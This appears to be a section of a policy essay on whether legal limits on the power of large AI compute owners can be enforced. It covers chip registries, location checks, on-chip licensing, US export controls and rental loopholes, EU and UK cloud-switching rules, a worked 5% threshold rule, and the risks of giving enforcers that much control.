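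Eight laws are too few to establish a rule, and historians remember these because they were important or notorious. Nobody can observe how much money companies would have spent, or how many armed guards they would have hired, without these laws. Most of the examples come from the United States, which gives political spending unusually strong protection. In 2004 Canada's Supreme Court upheld limits on what outside groups may spend on elections, partly to stop the wealthy from drowning out everyone else, a rationale American courts have rejected since 1976. Bennett and colleagues describe older republics in ancient Greece, Rome and medieval Italy, some of which redistributed land or restricted its sale to keep political power dispersed. Aristotle and Machiavelli knew of such laws and doubted that they could do much.

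## Whether barriers can be enforced on computing infrastructure

American regulators could break up the electricity holding companies partly because they could find out who controlled each power station. To enforce a barrier around compute, officials would need to know who controls the chips, and sometimes what the chips are used for.

### Why compute looks easy to regulate

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why governments find chips easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs take place in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A government can withhold chips by refusing a licence, but it can't take back a published algorithm. Officials can also measure computing, usually by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. Fewer than two dozen factories made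 advanced chips in 2023, so a government that wanted a serial number on every new chip would have few companies to deal with.

An electricity meter may show that a building is running at full power, but not what its chips are working on, since climate simulations use a lot of power too. Software that looks at signals such as power draw and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy. Those tests used data from cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tried the software on an operator that was disguising its work. Even perfect recognition of training would reveal little about political use, because a model answering questions for a campaign looks much the same from outside as one answering them for a hospital.

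Officials need to know what computers are being used for to enforce some barriers but not others. To enforce a limit on donations by large compute owners, they need a list of owners and the campaign accounts. To make sure a ministry has a second supplier, they need to see the ministry's contracts. But to stop a company from using its own machines to attack a network, they need to know what those machines are doing, and few existing tools provide that information.

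### What the tools can detect

Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some are ready now. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research, others need research and development, and a few are speculative. The table lists the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to a barrier around compute.

| Tool | What it can show or do | Readiness | Main gap |
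|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Ready now | Omit machines that companies run themselves |
| Inspections | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready now | Slow and labour-intensive |
| Reports of large training runs | Which developers trained very large models | Ready now | Rely on the developer's own figures |
| Customer identification | Who controls a customer, and its stated purpose | Near-term | Customers can use several providers |
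| Chip registry | Who holds each chip, from factory to scrapyard | Near-term | Says nothing about use |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | An elaborate relay might fake the signal |
| On-chip meters | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches | Stop a chip that has no valid licence | Needs research | Give great power to whoever issues licences |

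Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds is at most 750 kilometres away, allowing for the round trip, and can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have delayed it. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

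Customer identification is modeled on the rules that require banks to verify who their clients are. A cloud company could count the hours of chip time each customer used and alert a regulator when the total neared a set limit, without looking at the customer's code. But a customer could stay under the limit by spreading its work across providers. Training BLOOM, a large language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, as much computing as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Providers could spot the pattern if they pooled their records, though someone would then hold a database of every large AI customer.

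Reporting rules use fixed thresholds for training computation. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Both relied on the developers' own figures. A developer can also stay below a threshold by improving an existing model, training a small model to imitate a large one, or using more computing on each answer after training ends. A government can learn from an honest report that a powerful model exists, but not whom the model will serve.

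### Building the rules into chips

Some engineers want the chips themselves to enforce the rules. In one design, each chip contains about 10,000 small security blocks, and each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the block disables part of the chip until a new licence arrives. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Another design puts the chip in a sealed case with a guard processor that checks everything going in and out. It would be cheaper to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but these were built for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest to tamper with.

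Ansari cites an estimate that full development would take 18 months to four years, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread. Deployment could be faster if the supply of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year. One year after a mandate, chips sold before it would then make up 40% of all the computing power ever sold, and after two years they would make up 16%. But the mandate depends on a few companies making nearly all the advanced chips, and China is spending heavily to end its dependence on them.

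A domestic regulator would be policing companies with known buildings and accounts, so the chips would only have to make cheating cost more than obeying. They would not have to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The harder problem is that Google and Amazon design some of their own chips. A meter in those chips would come from the company it was supposed to measure, so someone independent would have to inspect the design.

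### Export controls as a trial

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is the only large-scale attempt to control who has compute, and it appears to have limited ownership more than use. Chinese companies own a small share of the world's AI compute, but they can rent chips that they can't buy. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

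Singh also reports a former OpenAI researcher's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow to be sold to China. Chip rental and smuggling can overlap. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese customers and is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

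The Commerce Department extended the controls to renting with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the computing power of about 750 H100s, roughly 0.1% of that at Amazon's site in Indiana.

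The rule addresses some obvious workarounds. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that the limit applies to linked data centres together, so dividing a customer's work between buildings does not avoid it. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knew it needed a licence. Operators that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also covers some chips already in place, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

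Officials can therefore check who the customer is without seeing inside the data centre to find out what the customer is doing. But the rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on social media. Someone still has to establish that a Chinese company is using its rented chips to recommend videos and not to train a model.

Congress may soon add location checks. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 3 December congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking exported chips. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly notes that the version a House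 committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections as one option but does not require surprise ones, so an owner might have time to move chips before the inspectors arrived.

The bill also shows how much regulators depend on the industry for technical advice. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet them. Foster, who supports the bill, said the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign AI cloud companies to use its tracking software.

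Nvidia had earlier helped weaken the controls. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that removed a bill giving American buyers priority in buying AI chips from that year's defence package. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million on the effort. That December the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Compute owners would have the same incentive as Nvidia to lobby against barriers to their own influence.

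A domestic barrier would be easier to enforce than export controls in one respect. The US government has to trace exported chips through foreign resellers and data centres, but it could demand an American owner's records, inspect its buildings and fine it. Determined buyers can find ways to rent computing power despite export controls, but this is weaker evidence that Amazon or Google could hide a large cluster from the US government.

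### Switching rights in Europe and Britain

Other rules leave the chips in place and limit what their owner can do with them. The most advanced of these is a right to switch providers, which would help a ministry that feared losing its service.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses rely on to reach their customers. In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers, although they fell short of the law's numerical thresholds (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). The Commission cited high switching costs and the growing role of AI tools in customers' choice of cloud. If it confirms that view, the companies will have six months to comply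 with rules on interoperability, customer lock-in and favouring their own services (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, 2026).

The Commission had planned to decide in November whether to designate Amazon and Microsoft, but had not done so by early December. TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026) reports that it was then expected to designate both within weeks. The two companies hold about 55% of the European cloud market. Google, which owns more AI compute than either, is third in that market and would not be covered. The EU's Data Act has its own rules on moving between clouds, and further changes under it take effect in January 2027.

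Britain has relied on voluntary changes. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recommended investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on their cloud services (CMA, *Cloud services market investigation*). The group had found that each company held up to 40% of the UK market and that customers very rarely switched. In March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to investigate for the time being, because both companies had offered to make changes (Mondaq, *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*, 2026).

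By October the two companies had stopped charging departing customers to move their data and had begun connecting their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA wants them to do more and may still open a full investigation. On 19 November it asked developers about two technical obstacles to moving: the systems that control who can log in, and Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines (CMA's *business software and cloud services* (2026)). The CMA has proposed strategic market status only for Microsoft's business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026)).

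Free data transfers remove only part of a customer's dependence. *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes two other obstacles: technical differences between clouds and the cost of retraining staff. A ministry that lost its service in a dispute would also need a backup and spare chips at a second provider, which neither the DMA nor the British commitments guarantee. These rules also don't limit an owner's political spending.

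### Equal access, separation and disclosure

An equal-access duty would make a cloud company serve rival AI developers on the same terms as its own laboratory. Charging both the same price would not be enough, because the laboratory pays its own parent company. If the company doubled its price from $2 to $4 per chip-hour, both bills would double, but only the rival would be worse off. Regulators would also have to decide who waits when chips are scarce, and an owner can easily find a technical reason to serve itself first.

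Separating cloud services from model development would remove the cloud owner's reason to favour its own laboratory. Neither the EU nor Britain currently requires this. Google would have to part with DeepMind, and Amazon might have to sell its stake in Anthropic. As with the railways that owned coal mines, the effect would depend largely on whether the law covered control or only the legal form of ownership. Separation would also make Cotra's scenario easier to stop. But it might slow progress where chip designers and model developers work closely together. The separated cloud company could also still cut off a ministry's access to its services.

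An owner's use of its own machines is especially hard to see because no customer receives a bill. A disclosure law could require the largest companies to report how much compute they devote to their own models and which unreleased models they are running. Without that information, nobody could enforce Cotra's proposed duty to sell internal models. Inspectors could check a company's total compute against its chip purchases and electricity use, but they would need its internal records to check how it divided that compute.

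Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason to place such duties on companies instead of models. Developers adjust their models almost weekly, and a legal definition of a frontier model soon covers ordinary ones. Rules for the company could cover everything it builds, including models it uses only internally. A company could not then avoid disclosure by renaming a model or keeping it off the market.

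### One rule worked through

Suppose a legislature bars any company with more than 5% of the world's AI compute from funding election campaigns or refusing a lawful government customer. Officials would first need a register of owners. A register of the five hyperscalers would cover 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks. But outsiders can't be sure that Oracle exceeds 5%, so owners would have to report their compute under oath, and officials would have to check those reports against chipmakers' sales.

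The register would not cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. The rule would restrain only Meta among the main AI donors in 2026. The legislature could count the compute a company uses as well as the compute it owns. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were a quarter of the world total, the total was about 20 million, of which OpenAI used about 9% at the end of 2025, Anthropic 6% and SpaceXAI 3%. The estimate for Anthropic ranges from about 4% to 9%, so the company could plausibly argue that the rule did not apply to it.

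The rule's limit on campaign spending would have little effect in the United States, because the court rulings that blocked earlier bans would also apply to it and executives could still spend their own money. Countries whose courts accept limits on outside spending could enforce it more fully, though they would need a matching limit on executives and large shareholders.

The other half would turn compute owners into something like a public utility. This is workable for plain machines at a published price, provided the law caps how much capacity a government can demand. It is much more troubling for AI models, because it would amount to the "all lawful uses" clause that the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. The law would also have to specify which governments it protected. If it protected all of them, Microsoft might have had to keep serving the Israeli unit that stored recordings of Palestinians'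 phone calls, as long as the work was lawful in Israel. If it protected only the owner's home government, foreign ministries would be no better protected than before.

Companies would adapt to the threshold in several ways.

- **Subsidiaries.** An owner could divide its chips among several companies and keep each below 5%. The law would have to add together everything under common control, as banking law does and as the new export rule does with its test of the ultimate parent.
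- **Leasing.** An owner could sell its chips to investors and rent them back for years. Counting both the owner and the long-term user would close most of this gap. The same chip would then count twice, which is acceptable if two companies can each decide whom it serves.
- **Foreign siting.** A company could build abroad, where local law might hide its holdings. A government could still count the worldwide holdings of companies based on its own territory, but it would have little hold over foreign ones. The United States could make disclosure a condition of buying American chips, as the export rule in effect does. Few other countries could.
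- **More efficient algorithms.** A company below the threshold could come to match what a larger one can do today. Ball puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. Even if the same result took only a quarter as much computing each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations now would need about 6 × 10²³ in two years.

A threshold based on share works better than a fixed number of chips as computing capacity grows, because the total rises with everyone's purchases. It works less well as AI becomes more efficient. If a 2% share became enough to run an army's planning or a national propaganda campaign, companies just below the 5% threshold could do either without crossing it, and the legislature would have to lower the threshold or measure dependence directly.

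The first half of the rule reduces a company's influence over the government, but the second weakens a check on the government by taking away the company's main means of resisting it. Someone persuaded by Friedman could accept the first half and reject the second. A republican might replace the second with a duty to give long notice before ending a service, which would protect the ministry and still let the company refuse new work.

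### Is compute the right thing to count?

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the amount of compute behind an AI system is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on devices roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. In China, someone assembled a set of images for training software to recognise the radar and missile parts of American destroyers. Such a system needs good data far more than a large cluster. Chinese companies have also trained leading language models on chips that complied with export controls.

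The objection is convincing against a law that treats a training run above some number of operations as a weapon, but less convincing against rules about a supplier's power over its customers. A company that runs a ministry's systems can shut them down whether or not any of its models is dangerous, a power that the maker of a small targeting model doesn't have. Compute matters for these rules because it is a scarce service that customers need. A company's share of the world's compute is only a rough measure of its power over them, since a company with 1% could host all of a small country's public services.

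Gupta and Reddie's point is much harder to answer when applied to armed force. A company that built drones running small, specialised models might never reach a compute threshold. Any barrier against private force would have to apply directly to weapons, attacks and the people who order those attacks. Compute records could serve as supporting evidence at most.

Training may also become harder to locate. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) on machines spread across continents and linked at ordinary internet speeds. In one run, the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, so an observer would have little traffic to notice. Nobody has shown that this method can produce frontier models, and serving hundreds of millions of users would still take a great many chips. Dispersed training is therefore a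 bigger threat to limits on training than to rules for large cloud companies.

Gupta and Reddie also warn that vague aims make thresholds easy to bargain away. They attribute the reversal on H200 sales partly to Washington's failure to define what it wanted the controls to prevent, which shifted the argument from security to commercial advantage. A law on conversion would be harder to weaken if it named the acts it was meant to stop, such as cutting off a public service during a dispute. Officials could then judge a proposed change to the threshold by whether it would make those acts easier.

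### The enforcer's power

A government that could see and control every large cluster would hold much of the power that barriers are supposed to keep out of private hands. It could use a chip registry to find an opponent's computers, or use licensing to punish a company that criticised it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that officials will use procurement law this way even without special control over chips. Remote off-switches would be far more dangerous, since whoever held the keys could shut down computers at hospitals and newspapers as well as at AI laboratories.

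Barnett and Scher (2025) would accept a great deal of state power over compute because they fear that people will lose control of advanced AI systems. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they want governments to build the capacity to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They still rate the risk of harmful lock-in, such as a lasting authoritarian regime, as medium under this plan, and as high if the United States builds advanced AI in a national project of its own. Their argument supports an emergency stop far better than it supports everyday control over who may use compute.

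Splitting the authority could reduce the danger of abuse. Engineers have proposed chips that would need licences from most or all of a group of governments, so that no single one could switch them off. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training as speculative. The scheme has no prototype, and its designers have not settled what happens when a government does not respond. A domestic version needs no new hardware. One agency could keep the register, a court could decide whether to restrict a company's service, and the legislature could receive regular reports. That arrangement depends on the court and legislature staying independent, as do most other protections against a government.

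Ball proposes another way to divide oversight, with private bodies certifying AI developers under government supervision. Developers would join voluntarily and gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, so no single regulator would control the industry. The scheme is meant for safety and would only partly work for limiting political power. Independent auditors could check a compute register, but a company that wanted influence more than legal protection could stay out. Companies would also have reason to choose the most lenient certifier, a danger Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

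Inspectors can also verify facts without the power to act on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts nuclear material and looks for signs of tampering, but it can't turn off a country's reactors. Ansari recommends a similar standard for chips, under which cheating may be possible but must leave evidence. Most of the rules considered here could work this way. A donation limit, a disclosure duty or a test of whether a ministry can change suppliers requires someone to read records and count machines, but doesn't require the ability to turn the machines off.
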